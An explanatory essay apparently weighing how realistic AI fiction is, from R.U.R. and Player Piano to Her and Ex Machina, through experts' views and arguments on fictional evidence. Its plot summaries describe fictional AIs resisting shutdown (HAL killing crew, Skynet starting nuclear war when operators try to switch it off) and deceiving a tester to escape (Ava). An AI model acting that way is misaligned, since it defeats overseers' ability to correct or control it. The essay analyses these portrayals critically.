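# How realistic are films and novels about artificial intelligence? Jobs, speed of progress, motives and attachment

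## What it means to call a story about AI realistic

Karel Čapek's play "R.U.R." introduced the word "robot" in 1920, and since then plays, novels and films have shown artificial intelligence (AI) taking over people's work, surpassing its makers, killing them and falling in love with them. For most of that time, nobody could compare these stories with real AI. Now that capable systems exist, journalists regularly ask the people who build and study them which stories are realistic, and their answers conflict, often about the same film.

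"Ex Machina" (2014) divides AI researchers most sharply. A young programmer spends a week at his employer's private estate, testing whether a humanoid robot called Ava is conscious. Scientific American asked researchers which films were most accurate for *Ghost in the Sell* (2017). Stuart Russell, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, named "Ex Machina" as his favourite AI film. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the film beautiful but its depiction of AI "completely wrong". CBS News put similar questions to researchers including LeCun for *When Hollywood does AI, it's fun but farfetched*, and listed the film as "most controversial" because they either loved it or hated it.

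The reasons they gave concern different parts of the film. Russell admired its portrayal of how hard it is to control a machine that can outwit its makers and whose objectives conflict with theirs. He also liked how it shows that people react to Ava as they do because she has a human shape. Some of the CBS News respondents similarly said that the film's machines stick to their programming and are indifferent to human values, with no spooky awakening. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, objected to the film's account of how AI gets built, which he said would take vast money and engineering: "Think Google, and not two guys in a garage." Dietterich and Russell can both be right, since a film can be accurate about what a machine might do and wrong about who could build it. LeCun gave no reason for his objection in the published interview.

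"Her" (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, gets a warmer reception, though the experts who praise it give different reasons. For *These movies do the best job of accurately capturing AI’s power*, published in Fortune magazine, Robison (2023) asked ten technology founders, executives and investors to pick one film each. Three chose "Her" and none chose "Ex Machina". Luis Ceze picked it for its natural conversation between person and machine. A.J. Shankar picked it for the idea of an always-on assistant with an excellent memory, and expressly set the romance aside. Richard Socher liked the ending, where the AIs get bored with people and leave them unharmed. These choices are weak evidence that the film is realistic. Robison asked for the most "accurate, nuanced, or prescient" film, which combines three different criteria, and one executive answered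 with "Moneyball", a baseball drama about statistics. Several of the ten also sell the kind of technology they were praising. Socher said that "Her" was one of his reasons for investing in Replika, which makes companion chatbots.

How realistic a film seems depends on which part of it is judged, as "The Terminator" (1984) and its sequels show. The researchers CBS News interviewed called the first film the least realistic of all, because of its robots and its machine that wants power. But when the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni scored scenes for technical realism in a Business Insider video on Dailymotion, "Terminator 2: Judgment Day" (1991) came top with 8, against 5 for "Her", 4 for "Ex Machina" and 2 for "2001: A Space Odyssey". MeinMMO, in *AI expert compares 9 sci-fi movies*, reported that an Arnold Schwarzenegger classic had won. Luccioni had scored only a clip in which the robot looks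 over vehicles and people and estimates their makes and sizes, a kind of object recognition that already worked. She doubted the hand-to-hand fighting, and the clip contained nothing about a computer that starts a nuclear war.

### Three kinds of plausibility

A story about AI can be realistic in at least three separate ways. It is technically plausible if someone could build its machine and the machine would behave as shown. It is economically plausible if its jobs, prices and institutions change as much as they would if the machine existed. It is psychologically plausible if its characters respond to the machine as real people would.

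A story about AI can be realistic in some respects but not others. In 2017, LeCun thought the technology in "Her" was extremely far off, but found it "fairly realistic" that someone would have a digital assistant and relate to it as a friend. Tuomas Sandholm, who built a poker program that beat top professionals, told Scientific American that chatbots were already relieving loneliness in China. That is a judgement about psychology, and it doesn't depend on a machine as advanced as the film's. In *Her Isn’t Realistic*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson granted that the film may describe how a person would respond to an AI like the one it depicts, but denied that it shows how human-level AI would change the world.

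David Kirby, who studies how filmmakers use science, has argued for separate scores of this sort. In *Fistful of science*, Kirby (2014) wrote that "accuracy" is a poor standard for inherently fictional works, and he preferred "plausibility" and "authenticity". He gave ten films marks out of 10 for scientific authenticity, imaginative use of science and enjoyment. "Moon", a film about a lunar miner and his clones, got 4 for authenticity and 9 for imagination. The pandemic thriller "Contagion" got 9 and 7. In "Contagion" he counted the laboratories, the epidemiology and the response of the US disease-control agency under authenticity, but he counted the film's account of how society at large would realistically respond under imagination. This leaves a gap in his scheme that matters for AI, because society's response can be checked too, and it is a large part of what can be checked in a story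 about machines that can do most people's jobs.

Few of the experts in these surveys considered whether a film's economy was realistic. They are mostly computer scientists and company founders, and they talked about robots, consciousness and companionship. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, was a rare exception in bringing up employment. He told Scientific American that driving for a living and sex work both had dismal long-term prospects. So a film's good reputation among AI researchers is some evidence that its machine is realistic, weaker evidence that its characters are, and almost no evidence that its economy is.

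Technical verdicts also go out of date faster than the other two. The novelist and critic John Scalzi judged the chatbots of around 2024 less intelligent than a chicken. In *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI*, he contrasted them with C-3PO, the "Star Wars" robot that improvises and lies its way past armed guards, and said the chatbots were incapable of creativity or ingenuity. His explanation of why film AIs act human has lasted better. He argued that screenwriters had no working AI to copy, so they modelled their characters on older creatures such as Frankenstein's monster, the vampire and the golem. Others would refuse to score these stories at all, because they see them as metaphors about people that were never meant as forecasts.

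A story can be wrong about how AI would cause harm and may still be right that AI is dangerous. Yisong Yue, a computer scientist at Caltech, took part in a public discussion of clips from films including "Terminator 2" and "The Matrix", in which machines keep humanity in a simulated world. Caltech's *From Sci-Fi to Sci-Fact* reports that he called many of the details of how AI might kill people "completely ludicrous", but thought any great harm would come about in some other way.

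### Human-level AI, and what existed at the end of 2026

Much of the argument over these stories is about human-level AI, meaning software that can do nearly all mental work about as well as a person. It does not need a body, a human face or consciousness, although films usually give it at least one of them. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and some stories go from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few scenes.

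At the end of 2026, AI systems came close to human level on much computer work, though unevenly. Shivam's review of the year, *AI in 2026* (2026), reported that AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps, could operate other software and write and test code. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could match most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He concluded "almost" in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing. The model wrote a research paper that he thought was close to a real contribution, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model never cut anything. The same model came first in a Google DeepMind test of 200 professional tasks, each of which would take a specialist three to eight hours. It met 56.6% of the harder requirements on a weighted average, according to Spider's Web's *Piszą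 wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026). Mollick's standard leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, which make up much of most jobs.

### Seven works

One of the works most relevant to the question, the play "R.U.R.", is about labour. A factory on an island makes robots out of artificial living matter and sells them so cheaply that they replace human workers everywhere. Its director promises that goods will cost almost nothing and that nobody will have to work. People stop having children. Then the robots, some of which a scientist at the factory has altered to make them more like humans, revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The play is technically implausible because no one can make workers this way, but its economics follow from its premise, since employers would replace human workers with robots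 that could do every kind of work for less.

Of the seven works, Kurt Vonnegut's novel "Player Piano" (1952) treats jobs most fully. Its machines have no desires and do not rebel. Engineers have recorded skilled machinists' movements on tapes that now run the factories, and a giant computer called EPICAC XIV plans what the country will produce. A small class of managers and engineers keeps its jobs. Most other people get a decent standard of living and a place in the army or on a public works crew, but nothing to do that they think is worthwhile. They eventually revolt and smash the machines, but almost at once some of them start repairing one for the pleasure of it.

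In "2001: A Space Odyssey" (1968), a machine's aims diverge from its makers'. The computer HAL 9000, which runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter, reports a fault in a component that turns out to be sound. Two astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL where it can't hear them, but it reads their lips. It kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation, and the survivor, Dave Bowman, shuts it down piece by piece. The film never explains the malfunction, but IoT For All's *The Best and Worst AI Movies* notes that the novel Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside it blames contradictory instructions. This affects how we judge HAL's motives, because the film leaves pride or fear possible, while the novel's HAL is a machine with badly specified orders. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, named "2001" in answer to Scientific American. CBS News listed it as the best AI film, though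 some of its experts blamed it for the myth that machines pick up a human hunger for power.

Skynet, the computer that controls American defences in "Terminator 2", develops the fastest of the seven. It goes into service in August 1997, learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware before the month is out. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war to exterminate people. The film covers this in a few lines of dialogue and mostly follows a captured and reprogrammed Terminator, sent back in time to protect a boy who comes to love it and treat it as a father.

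"Ex Machina" has no public catastrophe. Nathan, the head of a search-engine company, has built Ava and several earlier robots alone and in secret. He tells Caleb, the programmer, to test Ava for consciousness, and only later admits that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to escape. She wins Caleb's sympathy, gets out with his help, kills Nathan together with another robot, and leaves Caleb locked in the house. The Computer History Museum's *Sci-Fi In the Movies* describes her as far more self-aware and deceptive than the men expected. The film lets viewers see her either as a conscious being who wants her freedom or as a system doing very well at the task Nathan set. This ambiguity probably explains some of the experts' disagreement over the film.

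In the last two works, people and machines love each other, or seem to. Steven Spielberg's "A.I. Artificial Intelligence" (2001) follows David, a robot child whose makers built him to love one particular woman as his mother. She takes him in while her own son is gravely ill, but abandons him in a forest after the son recovers. David spends the rest of the film trying to become a real boy so that she will want him. Robots have taken over human jobs, and crowds pay to watch old robots being destroyed. Overcoming Bias points out that the robots' abilities improve gradually. LeCun told CBS News that the film was "reasonably realistic, except for the last scene", in which David gets one more day with his mother some two thousand years later. CBS News makes the common mistake of attributing that day to aliens. The beings who arrange it are robots, remote descendants of David's kind.

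In "Her", set in a near-future Los Angeles, Theodore Twombly writes personal letters for strangers. While going through a divorce, he buys a new operating system, which names itself Samantha, and within weeks they are a couple. *How Prophetic Was 'Her'?* (The Ringer, 2023) describes a scene in which Samantha composes a piano piece about how it feels to be on the beach with him, and adds that similar relationships had begun to appear in real life. Partnership on AI, in *15 AI Movies to Add to Your Summer Watchlist*, calls the film a realistic depiction of digital intimacy. Samantha has no body, and she recruits a woman to stand in for her, which goes badly. She later tells Theodore that she is talking with 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. Theodore and his friends keep their jobs throughout, although the software he bought could clearly write the letters. In the end, all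 the operating systems upgrade themselves until they no longer need matter, and they leave together for a place Samantha says she can't explain.

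## The case that fiction misleads as a forecast

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson complained that people kept calling "Her" a realistic portrayal of AI when its characters hardly use the AIs they have bought. Theodore pays a small sum for Samantha, an AI far more powerful than most human minds, and mainly chats with her, while he and his friends keep their well-paid jobs. Samantha corrects the spelling in the letters he writes for work and finds a publisher for a book of them, but his employer still pays him to write them. When the AIs depart a few months later, they won't even leave copies behind.

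Hanson compared this to a version of "Titanic" in which the iceberg cuts a big hole in the ship, but the characters only have to walk around the hole and get some welcome fresh air. The ship never sinks, and nobody fears it will. He also imagined a world in which children can buy nuclear weapons for a dollar at the drugstore. A few of them use the bombs to dig a fun cave, then someone misplaces all the world's bombs, and the story ends.

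In both comparisons, Hanson accepts the film's technology but objects to how the film portrays its consequences. When something very powerful is also very cheap, people will try it on everything it might be good for, so a story that shows one harmless use leaves out most of what would happen. The misplaced bombs stand for the departure of the operating systems, which means the film doesn't have to show any lasting effect.

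A reader who defended the film in the comments under the post agreed that desk jobs would inevitably go, but said these operating systems had only recently come on the market. That plausibly explains Theodore's salary, since firms take longer than a few months to reorganise. It doesn't answer the other half of the "Titanic" comparison. Nobody in "Her" worries about losing a job, and no employer or politician reacts. Real people would start to act on the prospect well before the first layoffs.

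Hanson thought Spielberg's "A.I." did much better. Its robots are worth a lot of money and take people's jobs. Robots in general get better gradually over the years, and any one robot improves only mildly during its life. Their minds are alien beneath their human-looking surfaces, and people don't feel much empathy for them. Hanson found three mistakes, which he called minor compared with those in most films about AI: the robots need no power supply, Spielberg suggests that love is much harder to imitate than lust, and the robots' designers treat modelling the details inside neurons as the key to high-level reasoning.

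All three mistakes concern how the machine works. An engineer might have objected more to a robot that never needs charging, but Hanson can reasonably overlook it because the film's society would look much the same if the robots plugged themselves in at night. However, one of the points he gave the film credit for is more doubtful than he allowed. When David begs for his life in front of a crowd that has paid to watch robots being destroyed, the crowd turns on the showman and David gets away.

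The television series "Black Mirror" annoys Hanson for the same reason as "Her". On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he estimated that about a third of its episodes included brain emulations, which are computer models of particular people's brains that behave as those people would. In "Rachel, Jack and Ashley Too", a company sells fans an emulation of a pop singer that chats with them and helps with their hair and clothes. Hanson said that this wouldn't be a crazy thing to sell, but he found it crazy that nobody in that world does anything else with emulations. Once they are cheap enough for that use, he argued, they are cheap enough to do every job. He expected them to disrupt society as much as the Industrial Revolution or even the invention of farming, and wrote a book, "The Age of Em", to show how. The episode supports his case more than he mentioned, because the toy turns out to hold the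 singer's whole mind, with a limiter that blocks most of it.

Writers have a good reason to change one thing and leave the rest of the world familiar, because an audience that has to learn a new economy and new manners has less attention left for the characters. Hanson also argued in *The Economics of Science Fiction* that the people who work hardest at realistic science fiction know engineering but seldom know any social science, so they combine reasonable physics or computing with "laughable economic assumptions". Economists know social science, but when they look more than a few years ahead they almost always ignore particular technologies and assume the economy will go on working much as it does today. Hanson has spent much of his career trying to fill this gap, so he has an incentive to see it as large. Still, computer scientists and company founders rarely mention the economy when they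 judge these films, which fits his explanation.

### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written for many years about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that no amount of expert advice, on economics or anything else, would turn a story into a forecast. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he reported that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, the first response mentioned the "Terminator" films, "The Matrix" or Isaac Asimov's robots. He thought this was a mistake for several reasons, even though the people who did it weren't claiming that the stories were true.

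One reason fiction misleads as a forecast is that a novelist has to decide whether a war breaks out, while a forecaster can give it a 20% chance. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying the only weapon that works against the Space Monsters, which has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword, a 20% chance of being an iron crowbar and a 45% chance of being a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge. Few people would read much of a novel written that way, so the author settles every detail, down to the colour of a character's earrings. Readers then group all these guesses under one short label and treat them as a single idea.

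He also argued that the hardest part of thinking about the future is working out which possibilities deserve attention, and that people who start from a film skip it. He measured evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds that a hypothesis is true. Suppose that a future like the one in "The Matrix", in which machines keep people in capsules, starts out as one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰, or about a million trillion trillion. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would bring the odds to one in favour against four. Ten more bits would bring them to 256 to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the capsules worth considering, and someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules hasn't gathered any of it. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can count the possible futures.

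The film provides almost none of this evidence. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and "The Matrix" would have been the same film whether or not the future held any capsules. At most, a story is evidence of what its author believes. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, but pointed out that an author's choices may have nothing to do with their best forecast.

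Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In an argument about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, an advanced traveller who doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that he was using details about a fictional character to defend a claim about real technology.

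He thinks films influence even people who know they are fiction. Viewers of "Terminator 2" didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet starts its war. But when someone says "suppose we build a very smart AI", they answer that this led to nuclear war in "The Terminator", as though it had really happened. Films also shape which questions people ask. People who begin with "The Matrix" think about robot armies and who will win, and overlook how many different kinds of mind an AI could have and how far the outcome depends on what its builders do at the start. A journalist who asks whether the future will be like "2001" or like "A.I." has already ruled out nearly every other possibility.

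Yudkowsky's evidence that films bias people's judgement is thin. He described his own conversations and cited research in which glimpsing a single word affected people's estimates of probability. From this he inferred that a two-hour film must affect them much more. He may be right, but he cited no study in which people estimated the risks of AI before and after watching a film.

### What each detail costs

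Better evidence supports a narrower claim, that people find an event more likely when it comes with a story about how it happens. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that same suspension. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Yet the forecasters gave the combination an average of 0.47% and the suspension alone 0.14%. Students made the same error, putting a California earthquake that causes a deadly flood at 3.1%, and a deadly flood anywhere in North America, from any cause, at 2.2%.

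Adding a plausible motive had a similar effect. Students read about a mild-mannered importer under police investigation and ranked several possible conclusions by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. When that option added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. Screenwriters often supply motives like this. It is easier to believe that Skynet attacks because its operators tried to switch it off than that it attacks for some unstated reason, but the version with the motive can't be more probable because it is a narrower claim.

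A story that makes many claims about the future is unlikely to be right about all of them, even if each one is likely. If it makes n independent claims, each with probability p, the probability that all of them are true is pⁿ. Three claims that are each 80% likely have about a 51% chance of all being true. With five such claims the chance is about 33%, and with ten it is about 11%. Ten claims that are each 90% likely would all come true only about 35% of the time, and a feature film makes far more than ten claims.

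The details in a story are seldom independent. If one invention makes the next more likely, the claims tend to come true together, and ten claims that are each 80% likely could in principle have a joint probability as high as 80%. If some claims make others less likely, the joint probability could fall to zero. "Her" has this second problem if Hanson is right. Very cheap, very capable AI may be likely some day, and well-paid letter writers are certainly possible, but each makes the other less likely. The probability of the whole story therefore depends on how likely each detail is given the ones before it.

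Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* advises readers to treat the word "and" in a forecast as a warning and to ask for separate support for each detail. In its example, a futurist describes a nanotechnology war that begins when China refuses to abide by an arms-control agreement. The futurist would need separate evidence that the country will be China. People often accept a whole forecast because they have been given good evidence for one part of it. Evidence that AI systems can deceive the people testing them, for example, would support one element of "Ex Machina" but not the idea that one man could build such a system at home.

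A story can probably be right about most things even when it is very unlikely to be right about everything. If it makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is 89%, but the chance that eight or more are true is 68%. That may be a good record for someone deciding what to prepare for, since they don't need to know what a dangerous AI will be called or in which month it will go into service.

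Tversky and Kahneman's results also allow a more favourable view of stories. The forecasters who read about an invasion of Poland may have learned from it that there was a believable route to a diplomatic break. If so, the other group's estimate of 0.14% was too low because they hadn't thought of that route. The two groups' answers still can't both be right, but the fault may lie partly with the people who had no story. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and help to show that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to judge how likely it is.

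### Which stories get told

Even if every author gave honest and well-judged details, audiences would see a biased sample of futures, because some futures make better stories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and no other civilisation replaces it. He wrote that this might be much more probable than human heroes fighting off an invasion of robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

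Bostrom argued that if films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, then futures that make good stories will feel more familiar than they should, and we ought to suspect ourselves of overrating them. To correct for this, he said, we should give more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. He thought the correction would shift probability towards catastrophes that are hard to turn into a story, and might raise our estimate of the total risk of catastrophe as well. Someone who dismisses dangerous AI because it sounds like a film may therefore be overlooking dangers that films don't show.

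He didn't claim to have shown the bias exists, and he called the research on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. But his observation about films has held up fairly well. "Melancholia" (2011) and "Don't Look Up" (2021) both end with the destruction of life on Earth, but the characters see the threat coming and have time to argue, grieve and behave badly. The robots in "R.U.R." kill nearly everyone, but only after a siege, and then inherit the world.

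Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, gave four reasons fiction can mislead as a forecast. The first is the need to entertain. Writers have to earn a living, and expensive films have to please a broad audience. He saw no reason to expect that what entertains people will also guide them well, and some reasons to expect the opposite, such as the appeal of extremes and the effort of following anything complicated.

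The second pressure is to give machines bodies, because audiences find them easier to follow that way. Writers therefore favor robots and androids, and people think less about algorithms, computer networks and other intelligence that is hard to picture. Even in stories about software, HAL has a glowing red eye and Samantha borrows a body. EPICAC XIV, the planning computer in "Player Piano", has more influence over daily life than any Terminator, but few people would name it first if asked for a fictional AI.

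Avin's third source is a lack of diversity, which he blamed more on which works get attention than on what people write. Science fiction has given marginalised writers an outlet, but a few very popular works dominate. Men from Europe or North America wrote "R.U.R.", "Player Piano", "2001", "Terminator 2", "A.I.", "Her" and "Ex Machina". People who take their ideas of the future from a few famous works get a narrower range of guesses than the whole genre could offer.

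The fourth is limited accountability. Audiences and critics seldom judge a work by how well it prepared anyone for the future. The date that "Terminator 2" gives for nuclear war passed without incident, and the film's reputation reasonably didn't suffer, but this means that nothing pushes writers to correct their mistakes. Of the four, this one most separates fiction from forecasting. Viewers who know that films favour robots and disasters can allow for both, but without a record of past errors they can't easily tell how much to allow.

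### Where the case is weaker

Avin conceded that misleading stories may do limited harm, because people have little better guidance and experts who try to provide it tend to do poorly too. Hanson's forecast is an example. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said he had asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the previous 20 years, as a percentage of the distance to human-level ability. The median answer was 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and from this he projected that human-level AI would take two to four centuries. That estimate now looks far too long, since AI systems came close to human level on much computer work by the end of 2026. "Her", which is set in the near future, came closer on the timing of a machine that can hold a long conversation.

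The economist Simon Kuznets apparently thought that science fiction writers had usually forecast better than economists. A post on Econlib (2006) quotes his fellow economist Robert Fogel, who recalled Kuznets saying that economists in 1850, and again at the end of the nineteenth century, had declared recent progress too fast to continue. Kuznets said that the most accurate forecasts of the past were to be found in science fiction. This is only a recollection of a remark, with no count of hits and misses, and people remember the hits. Fiction also predicted HAL for 2001 and Skynet for 1997, and neither arrived. The idea behind the remark is still sensible. Novelists may describe large changes that professionals would rather not mention, because a professional who predicts enormous change risks looking foolish and a novelist doesn't.

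In the case of AI, storytellers noticed the problem of control while most researchers were ignoring it. The statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person intellectually, and argued that it could design still better machines. Good (1966) wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was obedient enough to explain how they could control it. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

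Yudkowsky could accept all of this. Good worried because of an argument about machines that design machines, and that argument would have been just as strong if nobody had written a story about it. A story can suggest a hypothesis without being evidence for it. But someone who gets all their hypotheses from films will examine only the dramatic ones.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accused Yudkowsky of relying on fiction too. They complained that "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", the book he wrote with Nate Soares, offers parables where it should offer evidence. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story, and one of the book's three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The three critics founded the AI company Mechanize and say their own critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they are hardly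 neutral. Readers can still test an argument without the story used to explain it, so using one isn't the fallacy Yudkowsky described. But if a film can distort viewers' judgement even when they know it is fiction, the Sable story can distort readers' judgement in the same way. After reading a vivid account of one AI's takeover, they will probably overestimate how likely that route is, even if they accept that there are many others.

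### Tests for a story

These writers' criticisms imply some tests that a story about AI could pass. Hanson's is the easiest to apply. It is whether the story shows what else people would do with the machine, given what it can do and what it costs. Vonnegut's "Player Piano" passes because managers who can record one machinist's movements go on to record the others', and the results affect the whole country. "Rachel, Jack and Ashley Too" fails. The test also covers people's reactions, since a society that could see such a machine coming would be arguing about it.

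To follow Yudkowsky's advice about details, a reader writes out a story's claims one at a time and looks for a reason outside the plot to believe each one. Researchers did roughly this when some praised the way Ava escapes and others objected to the garage-sized operation that built her. Separating the claims also makes disputes over whether a film is "realistic" less heated, because people who disagree about the film often agree about most of its claims.

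Bostrom's and Avin's work suggests removing whatever is in a story for the audience's sake and looking at what remains. In "Terminator 2", a computer that can start a nuclear war doesn't need robot soldiers. Without the soldiers, the time travel and the sudden self-awareness, the film is about a military that hands its weapons to a system it can't safely switch off, a premise that is duller but harder to dismiss.

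Finally, the probability of an outcome is the total probability of all the ways it could happen, and a story shows only one of them. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who reason from scenarios overestimate the chance that a series of likely steps will all succeed, and underestimate the chance of a failure that could happen in many ways, each unlikely. A careful plan to keep an AI under control is such a series of steps, and a viewer who has ruled out Skynet has ruled out only one way the plan could fail.

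## The case that AI stories are metaphors, not forecasts

Many scholars of film and literature would say that stories about AI are mostly about people, and that the machines in them stand for something else. They would therefore say that Hanson judged "Her" by the wrong standard when he criticized it for getting the economy wrong.

Isabella Hermann, who coordinated a research group on responsibility and machine learning at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, made this case in *Terminator won't save us* (2018), a post for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. She granted that science fiction can look like an assessment of what technology will do, because it draws on real technology and real worries about it. But she thought writers mainly use the technology to tell stories about human wishes and fears. People have long wanted to create a being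 like themselves and dreaded that it would destroy them. Hermann found both feelings in "Frankenstein" and the Jewish legend of the golem, which are much older than computers.

Hermann argued that the AI has to become "almighty, magical or mystical" to serve such a story. Real AI translates documents, helps to detect cancer and sorts job applications, and it is hard to write a love story or a war story about software like that. So screenwriters give the machine a face and a will of its own. Avin also noticed that writers give machines bodies for the audience's sake, but he counted this as one of the ways fiction misleads. Hermann thought it misleads only people who mistake the robot for a prediction.

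She described the humanlike robot as a canvas on which writers depict people society treats as outsiders. The other characters show how humane they are by how they treat it. In "Ex Machina", she saw a feminist story of emancipation. She gave this reading only a few words, but much in the film supports it. Nathan controls the house and its locks. He keeps earlier female robots in wardrobes, and another, Kyoko, serves his meals and never speaks. He all but admits that he based Ava's face on the pornography Caleb had searched for. Caleb is kinder, but he is there to judge whether Ava counts as a person, and he likes to see himself as her rescuer. When Ava leaves him locked in the house, she is escaping the second of two men who wanted her for themselves. Read this way, the ending is not evidence of how a real AI would treat someone who had helped it.

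Hermann's reading also answers Dietterich's objection about two guys in a garage. A story about one man's total power over a woman needs one man and a remote house, so it wouldn't work with a realistic staff of thousands.

*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, a computational analysis of fictional AI, suggests that her account fits many stories. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the researchers found four types of AI, the most common of which looks human, uses language well and takes an independent role in society. Stories usually treat it as a metaphor for humans. Another type is automatic, generally can't learn, and often damages the human cause because it can't adapt. The tape-driven factories in "Player Piano" are closer to that type. It would be odd to read them as an oppressed minority, because Vonnegut was writing about what machines do to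 people's work.

### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works to identify the human concerns behind stories about AI. It sorted what people imagine about AI into four pairs, each made up of a hope and a parallel fear. The question of who is in control connects the two.

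| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against us |

Stories about work fit the pair of ease and obsolescence. In "R.U.R.", the factory's director promises people a life without work, and they become useless once they get it. Stories about love fit gratification and alienation. In "Her", Theodore buys a companion who suits him better than any woman he meets, which raises the worry that people with such companions will stop needing one another. Stories about rebellion fit dominance and uprising. The governments in "R.U.R." use robots as soldiers before the robots turn on everyone, and the Americans in "Terminator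 2" lose control of a weapon they built to protect themselves. The copied pop singer in "Rachel, Jack and Ashley Too" fits the remaining pair, since her mind can outlast her body but only as a product.

In a lecture at Cambridge, Dihal said the hopes easily turn into fears because people can't get what they want from AI without giving it humanlike qualities, and those qualities would allow it to refuse. If Samantha can love Theodore, she can also love 641 other people and leave. The Journal describes a similar idea from the writer George Zarkadakis, who sees love even in predictions that superintelligent machines will destroy us. He thinks they express the fear that partners and children might abandon us despite everything we did for them.

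These pairs describe what people imagine, which may have little connection to what machines can do. Cave and Dihal acknowledged this, but argued that such ideas can still influence how people develop, use and regulate AI. The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan (2023) objected to their method in *Orga is not Mecha*, arguing that such general categories leave out the history and culture behind each story, and that putting fiction together with nonfiction hides the difference between them. She thinks people who ignore this difference are doing serious damage.

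### The harm in reading stories literally

Heffernan traces the fear of superintelligent machines to a joke that mathematicians took seriously. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel "Erewhon" (1872), the people of an imaginary country become afraid that machines are evolving and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Butler later said he was illustrating a "specious misuse of analogy" between machines and living things. But in 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way "Erewhon" describes. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, later recommended taking science fiction seriously. Heffernan concludes that the source of their speculation was "fiction not science".

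This history is less damaging than she suggests. In the passage she quotes, Turing also gave his own reasons. He thought that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Those may be bad reasons, but showing that Butler was joking doesn't refute them. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on how myth and fiction have influenced AI research, acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether Butler was serious when he called for "war to the death" against machines in an 1863 article that it quotes.

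Heffernan is more persuasive about two films that Stanley Kubrick worked on. While making "2001", Kubrick consulted Good and Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Kubrick came to believe that people would soon share the world with machines at least as intelligent as themselves. He said that most advanced computer theorists thought such machines would inevitably develop fear, love, hate and envy. The studio promised in its advertising that everything in the film could happen within three decades.

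Kubrick had changed his approach by the time he was developing "A.I.", which Spielberg directed after Kubrick's death. He insisted on calling it a fairy tale and wanted to name it "Pinocchio". Brian Aldiss, who wrote the short story it was based on, worked on the script and complained that he couldn't get rid of the Blue Fairy. In the film, David, a robot boy, tells his adoptive mother that stories are real, then spends the rest of the film finding out that they aren't. Heffernan compares him to the AI industry, which she says can't tell fiction from fact either.

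Heffernan also reads "A.I." as a story about class. In the film, climate change has flooded the coastal cities, and David's adoptive parents live in comfort while crowds hunt discarded robots for entertainment. The robots can stand for the poor and displaced. She sees "R.U.R." as an attack on owners who describe any increase in speed as progress. An engineer in the play designs an artificial worker by leaving out every human quality that doesn't help production, and Heffernan thinks Čapek was criticising how factories already treated people.

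Kubrick's work is a problem for the claim that stories about AI were never forecasts. From what he said at the time, HAL was partly a forecast. He thought of "A.I." as a fairy tale, yet Hanson praised the society it depicts and LeCun called the film reasonably realistic. A film's accuracy evidently doesn't depend much on whether its maker was trying to predict anything.

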